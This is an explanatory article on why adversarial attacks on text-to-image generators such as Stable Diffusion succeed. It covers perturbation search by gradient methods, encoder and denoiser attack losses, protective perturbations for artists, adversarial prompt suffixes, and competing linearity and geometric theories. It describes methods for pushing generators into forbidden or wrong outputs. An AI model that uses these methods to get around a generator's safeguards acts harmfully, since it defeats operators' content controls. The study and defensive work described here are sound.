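# Why adversarial attacks on image generators work: the proposed explanations and the evidence for them

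## How image generators are attacked, and what needs explaining

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Many generators also take a picture as input, either to alter it or to learn what a particular person, object or style looks like. An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to one of these inputs that makes the generator produce the wrong result, such as a robot when the prompt was for a human, or a smear of coloured texture instead of an edited photograph. Szegedy and colleagues first reported the effect in 2014, in image classifiers (networks that sort pictures into categories). Many studies of attacks on generators followed around 2023.

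Some people attack image generators to make them produce images that the operator forbids. Others want to keep a generator from working on their own pictures. An artist can add a protective perturbation, a faint pattern spread over the whole image, to her paintings before she posts them, to stop people from using a generator to copy her style. Technically, this counts as an attack even though its purpose is defensive. Most of the experiments that help explain why attacks work used Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1, open models from 2022. Later models have replaced several of the parts those explanations involve, so older results may not apply to them.

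### From a photograph and a prompt to a new picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, which means it removes noise from a compressed version of an image and then turns the result back into pixels. A user might give it a photograph of a woman in a garden and the prompt "a woman on a beach".

The image encoder first turns the photograph $x$ into a much smaller array of numbers, the latent $z_0 = \mathcal{E}(x)$. The encoder is usually half of a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn together to compress images and restore them. The generator works on the latent until the last step, which saves a great deal of computation.

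Next the model mixes the latent with random noise. Chen, Dong and Xie (2024), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks against Latent Diffusion Model*, give the one-step form:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is noise from a normal distribution, and $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks towards 0 as the step number $t$ grows, so a large $t$ leaves almost nothing of the photograph and lets the model change more. A user who wants a light edit chooses a small $t$, which keeps the layout of the garden.

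The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, typically of 768 numbers. In Stable Diffusion, this encoder is the text half of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$ takes the noisy latent, the step number and the text vectors, and predicts the noise. It uses the text vectors through cross-attention, which lets each region of the picture draw more on some tokens than on others. The model removes some of the predicted noise, predicts the noise again, and repeats this until the latent is clean. A decoder, the other half of the autoencoder, then turns the latent into the picture of the woman on the beach.

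When the user supplies only a prompt, the model starts from pure noise and doesn't use the image encoder. A weakness in the encoder could therefore explain failures on perturbed photographs but not failures on altered prompts.

Developers train the denoiser to minimize its noise-prediction error, which is the average of $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\|_2^2$ over many images, steps and draws of noise. Attackers also use this quantity, as described below.

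### Searching for a perturbation

An adversarial perturbation $\delta$ is a small change to an input, chosen by optimisation to make a model fail. The perturbation budget $b$ is the largest change that the attacker allows. For images, it usually applies to each pixel value separately, so $\|\delta\|_\infty \le b$. Digital images store brightness in levels from 0 to 255, and work on classifiers often uses a budget of 8/255, which lets each value move by at most 8 levels. Protective perturbations tend to have larger budgets. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (Park, Kang and Ahn, 2026) allows 12/255, and *Mist* (Liang and Wu, 2023) allows 17/255.

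The standard way to spend the budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker picks a loss $L$, a number that should be high when the model fails, and computes its gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise $L$. Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Effective Protection Against Diffusion Based Mimicry Through Score Distillation*, write one step in essentially this form:

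$$x^{k+1} = \mathcal{P}\left[\,x^{k} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x} L(x^{k})\,\right]$$

The sign function discards the size of the gradient and keeps its direction, so every pixel moves by the full step $\eta$. The projection $\mathcal{P}$ then returns any pixel outside the budget to the nearest permitted value. When the attacker wants to raise the loss, the method moves up the gradient, even though it is called gradient descent. Liang and Wu took 100 steps of 1/255, or one level, each. These steps could move a pixel by as much as 100 levels, but the projection limits the change to 17. A pixel that always moves the same way reaches this limit after 17 steps, and the remaining steps revise which pixels should be up and which down.

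Two losses account for most attacks on images, and *DIA* (2025) credits them with setting the pattern for later work. One raises the denoiser's noise-prediction error:

$$L_{\text{denoiser}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)-\epsilon\|_2^2$$

The attack keeps the network fixed and changes the image to increase the same error that the network was trained to reduce. AdvDM introduced this objective, which papers often call the semantic loss because the edited pictures come out with chaotic content.

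The other loss ignores the denoiser altogether. The attacker picks some unrelated target image $y$ and pulls the latent of $x$ towards the latent of $y$:

$$L_{\text{encoder}}(x) = -\|\mathcal{E}(x)-\mathcal{E}(y)\|_2^2$$

PhotoGuard, a 2023 tool against unwanted photo editing, perturbs a photograph so that the numbers reaching the denoiser resemble those for a target image. A person looking at the perturbed photograph still sees the original scene, such as a woman in a garden. Liang and Wu use a weighted sum of the two losses. Chen and colleagues describe another variant that runs the entire generation process and computes gradients back through every denoising step, which takes a lot of computation.

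The names of the two losses can mislead, because an attack may do its damage in a different component from the one its loss targets. The noisy latent $z_t$ depends on $\mathcal{E}(x)$, so the gradient of the denoiser loss passes back through the image encoder before it reaches the pixels. An attack designed to raise the denoiser's error may therefore succeed mainly by distorting the encoder's output.

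### Three places to attack

Attacks on an input image disrupt a single use of a trained model without changing its weights. When someone uploads the perturbed photograph to edit it, fill in part of it or produce variations on it, the result is spoiled.

Attacks on the prompt change its words. A common form is the adversarial suffix, a few tokens added to the end of an otherwise ordinary prompt. A token can't be changed by a small amount as a pixel can, so the attacker limits the number of tokens rather than the size of the change, and searches over combinations of tokens. CLIP's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, which gives roughly $3\times10^{23}$ possible five-token suffixes. That is too many to try one by one, so these attacks also need gradients or some other guide to the search.

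Attacks on fine-tuning images affect a generator indirectly, through later training on those images. Personalised fine-tuning trains a generator further on a few pictures so that it learns one person, object or style. DreamBooth, a widely used method, changes the denoiser's weights, while textual inversion keeps the weights fixed and learns a vector for an invented word. The owner of the pictures perturbs them before anyone trains on them, hoping that the resulting model will be unable to reproduce the subject. She has to compute the perturbation with the original weights because the model it is meant to affect does not exist yet, and the training that follows reduces the error she raised.

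Success at one of these does not carry over to another. Chen and colleagues computed perturbations with the denoiser loss restricted to different ranges of $t$. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, perturbations computed on late steps were the most effective at spoiling image variations and the least effective against textual inversion. Results can differ even between two kinds of fine-tuning. Liang and Wu perturbed Van Gogh paintings and measured the outcome by FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), which is higher when generated images differ more, statistically, from reference images. Against textual inversion, the denoiser loss scored 466 and the encoder loss 419, compared with 238 for untouched paintings. Against DreamBooth, the encoder loss did better, scoring 393 to the denoiser loss's 376, compared with 274 for untouched paintings. These are small tests on one painter and an early model, and the DreamBooth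 gap is narrow, but they give reason to doubt that a single explanation will cover every attack.

### What counts as failure

Researchers agree on a simple definition of a successful attack on a classifier. An image $x$ has a correct label $c^*$, and the attack succeeds if the model's most probable label for $x+\delta$ is something else while $\delta$ stays within the budget. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses this definition to measure robustness in the usual way, as the share of test images for which no such $\delta$ exists. Nobody can check every $\delta$, so in practice researchers run strong attacks and count the images the model still labels correctly, which can overestimate robustness but not underestimate it.

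A generator has no single correct output $c^*$. Countless pictures would satisfy "a woman on a beach", and the model produces a different one for each noise sample, so one bad picture may be due to chance. Researchers therefore use substitute measures of an attack's success. *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks* (Shahgir, Kong and colleagues, 2023) sorted images into those that matched the attacker's target, those that matched the original prompt, and those that matched neither or both. It counted a suffix as successful if most of the images it produced matched the target. Three volunteers judged 200 images, and the best automatic judge, a vision-language model, agreed with their majority verdict 79 per cent of the time, so the success rate has a sizeable measurement error.

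Measures of image quality have other problems. FID has no threshold at which a generator has failed. In Chen and colleagues' tests, variations on unperturbed images already scored 164 with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 196 with 2.1, so only the rise above that level is meaningful. Different measures can also disagree. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on faces protected with Anti-DreamBooth. Compared with no protection, the generated faces looked less like the person, with a likeness score of 0.31 instead of 0.44, but they were also cleaner, scoring 10.0 instead of 14.4 on BRISQUE, an automatic rating of visible distortion. Whether the protection worked depends on what its user wanted to prevent. Grainy but recognisable output does little for someone worried about impersonation, but it may satisfy a painter who wants imitations to be unsaleable.

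### Finding an attack is not explaining it

Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for a harmful perturbation within a set budget around a given image. Success proves that such a perturbation exists but doesn't explain why. An explanation should predict where attacks will fail, or which change to the model would prevent them.

The loss that an attack optimizes may not explain why the attack works. Xue and colleagues report that raising the noise-prediction error garbles edited images, and that lowering it blurs them, which also serves as protection. If both changes spoil the edit, the size of the error cannot be the whole reason. Park and colleagues found something similar for fine-tuning. The perturbation that raised the error most, from 40.5 to 57.4 on their scale, reduced the likeness score only from 0.41 to 0.35. Another perturbation raised the error less, to 52.1, but shifted it in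 the same direction for every image, and the likeness score fell to 0.07.

Researchers have repeatedly said that the cause is unsettled. Shahgir and colleagues wrote in 2023 that, despite all the work on attacks, "the reasons for their effectiveness remain underexplored". Xue and colleagues wrote the same year that the mechanisms behind the two image losses "remain unexplained". Attacks on classifiers have been studied for longer, but their cause is also disputed. Gorton and Lewis wrote in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) that "there is no widely accepted explanation", and Salvatore and colleagues still described "a phenomenon with mysterious origins" in 2026. These statements should be discounted somewhat, because each paper goes on to offer its own explanation, which gives the researchers a motive to stress that one is needed. But the explanations conflict,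 and new ones are still being proposed more than ten years after adversarial examples were first reported.

Some papers claim to have found the cause. *CAHS-Attack* (2025), a study of prompt attacks on Stable Diffusion, traces the vulnerability to the "intrinsic fragility" of the CLIP text encoder. Even if this correctly locates the weakness, it doesn't explain why the text encoder is fragile or whether a different one would be less so.

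### The facts to be explained

Adversarial perturbations work where random changes of the same size do not. This is the defining observation about attacks on classifiers, but there is little direct evidence of it for generators. Liang and Wu compared their optimised perturbation with random Gaussian noise under the same 17/255 limit, cropping and resizing the altered paintings before fine-tuning on them. Only the optimised perturbation still spoiled the imitations, but they show this in sample pictures, without measurements. An explanation must also account for how the perturbations look. Gorton and Lewis list a noise-like appearance among the standard features of attacks on classifiers, whereas Liang and Wu found that perturbations made with the encoder loss look more like a watermark in the painting's background.

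Attacks disrupt some components of an image generator but not others. Xue and colleagues compared how far an attack moves the pixels with how far it moves the latent, after putting both on a common scale, and found that the latent could move ten times as far. When they attacked the latent directly, allowing changes nearly ten times as large as those allowed for pixels, the denoiser still predicted sensible noise. This is hard to explain if all neural networks are equally fragile, unless the attack on the denoiser was weak.

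Some targets are far easier to reach than others. By adding suffixes to prompts for Stable Diffusion 2.1, Shahgir and colleagues turned a human dancing in the rain into a robot in 60 per cent of attempts, but never turned a robot into a human. Image attacks also depend on the target. Liang and Wu used the encoder loss to pull the latents of paintings towards four different pictures before DreamBooth training. With the same perturbation budget, a plain black target raised FID from 274 to 326, while a photograph of a building raised it to 498. These differences suggest that an attack's success depends on more than how far a small change can push a network.

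Attacks transfer only in part. Transfer is the success of an attack on a model other than the one it was made for. Park and colleagues computed PhotoGuard perturbations on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then fine-tuned three models on the protected faces:

| Model fine-tuned on the faces | Likeness, no protection | Likeness, PhotoGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
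| SDXL | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The protection works almost as well on Stable Diffusion 2.1 but fails on SDXL, a larger model from 2023. Four other older methods in the same test did no better on SDXL, though Park and colleagues' own method still lowered the SDXL score to 0.46. *Location Matters* (2026) reports a smaller loss. With perturbations computed on Stable Diffusion 2.1, 97 per cent of the images from that model contained no detectable face, compared with 99 per cent for version 1.5 and 69 per cent for SDXL. SDXL replaced the autoencoder, the text encoders and the denoiser all at once, so neither result can show which replacement weakens the protection.

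Perturbations can also transfer better than a simple account would predict. Chen and colleagues found that some perturbations computed on Stable Diffusion 1.4 harmed version 2.1 more than perturbations computed by the same method on 2.1 itself. Those computed on 1.4 raised FID from 196 to 252, while those computed on 2.1 raised it to 202.

There is less evidence for models released after SDXL. *BlurGuard* (2025) transferred perturbations from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev and outperformed PhotoGuard on every measure. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reported visible damage on Stable Diffusion 3, whose denoiser is a transformer rather than the U-Net used in older versions, but described that result as preliminary.

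## Linearity: many tiny changes add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that adversarial examples fool image classifiers because deep networks are too linear: their outputs change too steadily as the input moves in a given direction. They wrote that "linear behavior in high-dimensional spaces is sufficient to cause adversarial examples". A picture contains thousands of pixel values, often hundreds of thousands, so an attacker who nudges each one the right way gets a large total effect from changes that nobody notices. The usual guess had been nearly the opposite, that deep networks were too irregular. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that wrong answers sit in countless tiny pockets scattered among the right ones.

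### Aligned changes and random ones

Take a single linear unit, which multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the results, giving $w\cdot x$. An attacker may move each value by at most $e$. The output then moves by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$, and every term in that sum is as large as possible when $\delta_i$ has size $e$ and the same sign as $w_i$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le e} w\cdot\delta = e\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i| = e\,m\,n$$

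Here $m$ is the average size of a weight. The total effect grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on the change to each pixel stays at $e$.

Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by $e$. About half the terms are negative and most of the sum cancels. Its typical (root-mean-square) size is $e\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. If the weights come from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the aligned change is about $e\,n\,\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$ and the random one about $e\,\sigma\sqrt{n}$, so the aligned change is larger by a factor of

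$$\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}}$$

For a 32 by 32 colour image, $n$ is 3,072 and the factor is 44. For a 512 by 512 colour image, the usual size for early versions of Stable Diffusion, $n$ is 786,432 and the factor is 708.

If $\sigma$ is $1/\sqrt{n}$ and pixel values run from 0 to 1, the unit's ordinary output is typically no larger than 1. With a budget of 8/255, random changes move the output by about 0.03 at either image size, but aligned changes move it by 1.4 for the small image and by 22 for the large one.

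The advantage is smaller for a unit that takes input from fewer pixels. In the first layer of a convolutional network, a unit often takes input from a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours. That is 27 numbers, which gives an advantage of only about a factor of 4. Later layers combine many patches, so the advantage can build up through the network, but the formula no longer gives its size.

This arithmetic explains why optimised perturbations work where random ones of equal size fail. It also suggests that training on random noise should give little protection, as Goodfellow and colleagues found. Their network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4 per cent of adversarial examples. Two networks trained with different kinds of random noise misclassified 86.2 and 90.4 per cent, while one trained on adversarial examples misclassified 17.9 per cent.

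### Why a single step often works

Real networks aren't linear, but their designers choose parts that behave in nearly linear ways because such networks are easier to train. The common ReLU unit, for example, passes positive values through unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. If a network is close to linear around an image, its gradient plays the part of $w$, and one step should be enough:

$$\delta = e\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x J(x)$$

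Here $J$ is the loss used in training. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It is PGD with a single step that uses the whole budget. With a budget of 0.25, a quarter of the brightness range, it made a simple linear classifier misclassify 99.9 per cent of handwritten digits. The changes were easy to see, but people could still read the digits. In one example from the same paper, changing a photograph's pixels by about one brightness level was enough to fool GoogLeNet, a large classifier.

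The network's outputs also rose and fell in nearly straight lines along the attack direction. The wrong answer persisted over a wide range, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. A different type of network, whose units respond only near particular points, still got 55.4 per cent of attacked digits wrong, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was only 1.2 per cent.

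Mathematicians have since proved versions of the argument for networks with random weights. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) covers networks whose layers get narrower. In most of these networks, most inputs have an adversarial perturbation of length on the order of $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input values. Ignoring an unknown constant factor, that is about 2 per cent of $\|x\|$ for a 32 by 32 image and 0.1 per cent for a 512 by 512 one. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves the claim in its title, and *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) extends the result to deeper networks, giving near-linearity as the reason. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) adds that purely geometric arguments can explain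 why adversarial examples are everywhere, but not why one gradient step finds them. These proofs show that the weakness can exist before any training, but not that trained networks fail for the same reason.

### Are larger images really worse?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the unit's response to the image itself grows with the number of pixels, just as the effect of the perturbation does, and that the ratio between the two is what matters. They trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s, first on images of 28 by 28 pixels and then on the same digits enlarged to 200 by 200. Both versions had an error rate of 2.7 per cent, and fooling them took almost the same change per pixel, even though the larger images had more than 50 times as many pixels.

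Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, defended a corrected form of the original claim. Developers start training with weights whose typical size scales as $1/\sqrt{d}$, to keep signals from exploding or dying out as they pass through the layers. The effect of the aligned change is a sum of $d$ terms of that size, so it grows as $\sqrt{d}$ rather than $d$. To remove this growth, the gradient at each pixel would have to shrink as $1/d$. The paper's proof covers many standard architectures at the start of training, but not networks with residual connections (shortcuts that carry a signal past a layer), which Stable Diffusion's image encoder and denoiser both use.

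They then tested trained networks, enlarging small photographs from 32 to 256 pixels a side by copying pixels. The summed gradient and the vulnerability both grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, although the larger images contained no new information. Strong adversarial training removed this dependence on image size but lowered accuracy somewhat.

The weights can explain why the two experiments seem to conflict. Tanay and Griffin's weights followed the shape of the digits, so the response to a digit grew with image size as fast as the response to an attack. When weights bear little relation to the image, the contributions to the ordinary response mostly cancel. That response then grows only as $\sqrt{n}$, so attacks become stronger relative to it as images get larger. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' trained networks behaved more like this second case unless something in training prevented it.

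*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) also finds that larger images are easier to attack. On one dataset, the average squared change needed to fool classifiers fell about fifteenfold as images grew from 64 to 400 pixels a side. Taking the square root, the change in brightness shrank to about a quarter, whereas strict $\sqrt{d}$ growth would have shrunk it to about a sixth. This is decent evidence that image size matters, but geometric explanations also predict a size effect, so it doesn't single out linearity as the cause.

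### Tilted boundaries

Linearity alone can't be enough to produce adversarial examples, because some linear classifiers have none. Tanay and Griffin built two classes of 100 by 100 images. The left half was always random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half, so the only way to fool it was to turn the right half grey and then the opposite colour, which anyone would see.

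Their alternative concerns where the classifier draws its boundary. The simplest boundary between 3s and 7s lies halfway between the average 3 and the average 7, at right angles to the line joining them. To cross it, a 3 has to change enough to look noticeably like a 7. But real images hardly vary in some directions, such as certain fine-grained pixel patterns. A boundary can tilt along one of these directions and still sort nearly every real image correctly, because almost no images lie far along it, but the tilt brings the boundary much closer to all of them.

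For normally distributed data, Tanay and Griffin worked out how many images change class as the boundary tilts from angle $\theta_1$ to angle $\theta_2$. If $r$ is the variance along the tilting direction divided by the variance across it, the share is

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\left(\sqrt{r}\,\tan\theta_2\right)-\arctan\left(\sqrt{r}\,\tan\theta_1\right)\right]$$

When $r$ is one millionth, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the class of only 0.2 per cent of images, so ordinary test accuracy would barely change. But the distance from a class average to the boundary is proportional to the cosine of the angle, so it shrinks by a factor of about six.

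In their experiments, the amount of tilt depended on regularisation, a penalty that discourages large weights. The 3-versus-7 classifier was tilted about 4 degrees from the simplest boundary with strong regularisation and about 83 degrees with weak regularisation. At 83 degrees it had begun to overfit, and its adversarial perturbations had changed from recognisable digit shapes to something like random noise. The linear argument doesn't predict this change, so it is evidence for tilting.

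It is less clear whether the boundaries of deep networks tilt in the same way. Tanay and Griffin hypothesized that they do, and *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectured that adversarial training works by removing the tilt. Tilting supplements the idea that small aligned changes add up more than it replaces it, since a tilted boundary can be perfectly flat, and it gives a reason why some directions are dangerous. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) takes a similar position: linearity makes gradient attacks possible, but something else makes particular directions sensitive.

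### Steep or straight?

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the assumption of linearity directly. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces joined together, and they found a way to compute every piece that a straight line through the input space crosses. The line from an image to its adversarial version crossed many pieces, and usually more than a line of equal length in a random direction. If the linear account were literally true, both images would lie on the same piece. Using the gradient at the original image to estimate the gradients further along the line also gave an average error above 250 per cent.

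They also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear pieces along a given line. These robust networks were therefore more linear, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that excessive linearity makes networks vulnerable.

Distinguishing steepness from straightness resolves part of the difficulty. A straight function with a gentle slope is safe. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the vulnerability of their classifiers tracked the average size of the gradient almost exactly, regardless of the training method. So "too steep" describes the fault better than "too linear", although the function also has to be straight enough for its gradient to give the attacker the right direction.

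That close match came from a budget of 0.5 per cent of the brightness range, whereas the protective perturbations of Park and colleagues and of Liang and Wu use budgets roughly 9 and 13 times as large. Curvature should matter more over these longer distances, making the linear approximation less accurate. Salvatore and colleagues make a related objection, that linearity does not easily explain why repeated steps work better than a single step.

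Researchers still use the linear account, sometimes as an assumption. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), a study of classifiers trained on deliberately altered images, measures how linear a network is by how badly FGSM damages its performance. This measure assumes the link between linearity and vulnerability, so the results can't be evidence for it. Robustly trained networks would also count as less linear by this measure, the opposite of what Sotoudeh and Thakur found when they counted the linear pieces.

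### Image encoders, denoisers and prompts

The image encoder fits the argument better than a generator's other components, because it takes in a great many continuous pixel values and processes them in a single pass. The factor of 708 is still too high, since each position in Stable Diffusion's latent corresponds to a block of 8 by 8 pixels. A linear unit whose only input was that block's 192 numbers would give an aligned change a factor of about 11, though the real encoder also draws on the surrounding pixels. Xue and colleagues measured how the encoder stretches perturbations, and their result is compatible with this argument but could have other causes. A stricter test would check whether the latent moves in proportion to the perturbation budget, and whether one attack step moves it nearly as far as a hundred.

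The linear argument fits the denoiser less well. Mixing the latent with noise shrinks the perturbation to $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ times its size before it reaches the denoiser. In an exactly linear denoiser, the noise would offer no real protection, because the response to it would just add to the response to the perturbation. But a real denoiser's gradient depends on the noisy latent and the step number, so the best attack direction changes from one draw of noise to the next, and a single perturbation has to work for all of them. If the best directions for $K$ draws were completely unrelated, the average gain would fall by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$, or about seven for 50 draws. They are probably related to some extent, but the linear argument doesn't show how much, or whether an error at one denoising step grows or gets corrected at the next.

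Learning to generate images does not necessarily protect a model from adversarial attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a model that had learned the distribution of handwritten digits and could also classify them, and it misclassified 97.5 per cent of the perturbed digits. But the model was small and worked quite differently from a diffusion model, and the attack had a perturbation budget of 0.25.

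The argument hardly applies to prompts, because swapping whole tokens leaves no tiny changes to add up. Shahgir and colleagues use a linear approximation to estimate which tokens are worth trying, but they then run the candidate prompts through the text encoder to get their true scores, which would be unnecessary if the estimates were accurate. Genetic algorithms, which need no gradient, have also found successful prompt attacks on Stable Diffusion. The linear approximation speeds up the search, but that is not evidence that linearity makes the text encoder vulnerable.

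## High-dimensional geometry: failures are near almost every input

Geometric explanations rely on the fact that a region can fill only a small share of a high-dimensional space and still lie close to nearly every point in it. So if a network fails on a small share of its possible inputs, most inputs may have a failure nearby, however steep or linear the network's response is. Mathematicians have proved versions of this for several idealised kinds of data. The conditions for these proofs hold exactly for the random noise from which a diffusion model starts, but much less well for photographs and prompts, the usual targets of attacks.

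### Concentration of measure

On a globe with a radius of 1, the band within 0.09 of the plane of the equator covers 9 per cent of the surface, but on a sphere of the same radius in 500 dimensions, it covers about 95 per cent. A point on that sphere has 500 coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about $1/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.045. A point's height above the equator is one of these coordinates, so it is nearly always small. The same is true of an equator drawn in any other direction. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure, where "measure" means the size or probability of a set.

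Suppose a network's failures form a cap around the north pole that covers 1 per cent of the surface. On the globe, the cap stops at a latitude of about 78 degrees, and a point on the equator is 1.4 away from it. In 500 dimensions, the cap reaches down to a height of 0.10, so every point in the northern half lies within about 0.1 of a failure. A theorem called the isoperimetric inequality shows that failures covering the same area in any other shape would be near at least as much of the sphere.

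### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested the idea on artificial data. They drew points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and trained networks to identify which sphere each point came from. One network, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then used PGD to search for errors from random starting points on the inner sphere, moving each point back onto the sphere after every step so that it stayed in its class. The nearest error they found was on average 0.18 from the starting point, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

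Their theorem covers any classifier that gets a share $p$ of the inner sphere right, where $p$ is at least one half. The average distance from a random point to the nearest error is then at most on the order of

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of dimensions, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a share $p$ of a standard normal distribution lies. In 500 dimensions, the limit on the distance is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1 per cent and 0.21 for one in a million, so making errors ten thousand times rarer only roughly doubles it. Three quite different networks, the largest with 29 million parameters, all came close to this limit.

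The theorem assumes that points are spread evenly over the sphere and that the classifier makes some errors, so it doesn't show that errors are unavoidable. A simple network of squaring units learned a perfect solution from unlimited training data, so it had no adversarial examples. When it was trained on a million points, most of its 500 coefficients were wrong, even though its estimated error rate was below one in a billion. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another way to classify these spheres robustly. Two random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always about $\sqrt{2}$ times the radius apart, which is 1.41 for the inner sphere and 1.84 for the outer one. Linking points that are at most slightly more than 1.41 apart therefore connects the inner points and leaves the outer points isolated, even after small perturbations.

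The limit was much less informative for real images. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of failures that covered 1 per cent of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and lay 6.59 away from a digit on average. Failures can be this far away because digits vary much more in some directions than in others, and the failures can lie far out along a direction of large variation. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent had errors only 1.3 away. A classifier with a similar error rate could have been about five times as robust under the same geometry, so most of that network's vulnerability must have some other cause.

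### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, asked whether even the best possible classifier must be vulnerable. They treated an image with $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1 as a point in an $n$-dimensional cube. Their theorem requires the classifier to assign class $c$ to no more than half of the cube. It also involves $U_c$, the highest density that images of the class reach anywhere, which is 1 if they spread evenly over the cube and larger if they crowd together. A random image of the class is then either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance $s$, with probability at least

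$$1-U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi s^2}}{2\pi s}$$

If $U_c$ and $s$ are both 1, this is 99.97 per cent. A distance of 1 is small, since opposite corners of the cube for a 32 by 32 colour image are 55 apart.

But photographs are far from evenly spread, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, and even slight crowding can make the guarantee useless. For example, a perturbation of 8/255 at every pixel of a 512 by 512 colour image has a length of 28. If a class spreads evenly over 99 per cent of each pixel's brightness range, the formula gives a negative number at that distance, so it guarantees nothing, although adversarial examples may still exist. If real images lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the cube, $U_c$ is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest thickening the surface with a little random noise before applying the argument.

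The theorem is also weak for the per-pixel budgets that most attacks on image generators use. With a limit of 8/255 on each pixel, the formula gives a negative value even when $U_c$ is 1. A tighter version helps when the classifier assigns only a very small share of the cube to a class.

Image size matters less than the theorem seems to suggest. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that the best possible classifier is just as hard to fool at any size if the perturbation grows in proportion to the image's side length. Ordinary training still produced more fragile classifiers for the larger digits, as it did for Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' enlarged photographs, so the extra fragility comes from training rather than geometry. Shafahi and colleagues also found that classifiers of small colour photographs were far easier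 to fool than classifiers of digits enlarged to nearly the same number of pixel values. They concluded that the variety of the images matters more than the number of dimensions.

### Images from a smooth generator

A different premise avoids the problem of how photographs spread through pixel space. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that every image comes from a generator that takes $d$ normally distributed random numbers and turns them into pixels. They also assumed that the generator is smooth, so that a small change in the random numbers makes only a small change in the picture. In the simplest version, the generator has a Lipschitz constant $\lambda$, meaning that it never stretches a distance by more than this factor. If no class accounts for more than half of the images, the share of images that a perturbation of length $s$ or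 less can push into another class is at least

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-(s/\lambda)^2/2}$$

For $s=2\lambda$, the figure is 83 per cent. After rescaling, a typical image has length about $\sqrt{d}$, so the perturbation is relatively small if $\lambda$ is much less than $\sqrt{d}$. The generator could also have produced the perturbed image.

The result applies to any way of sorting images into classes, including a person's. Fawzi and colleagues concluded that if people are hard to fool with small changes, no smooth generator with a very large number of random inputs can describe natural images accurately. They noted that a generator that uses a different function for each class need not be smooth. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) derives limits for such generators. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional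 Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extends isoperimetric arguments to convolutional networks with random weights.

Fawzi and colleagues also proved that two accurate classifiers usually share some perturbation that fools both. This does not by itself explain transfer, because an attacker who has only one of the models still needs a way to find the shared perturbation among the many that fool only that model.

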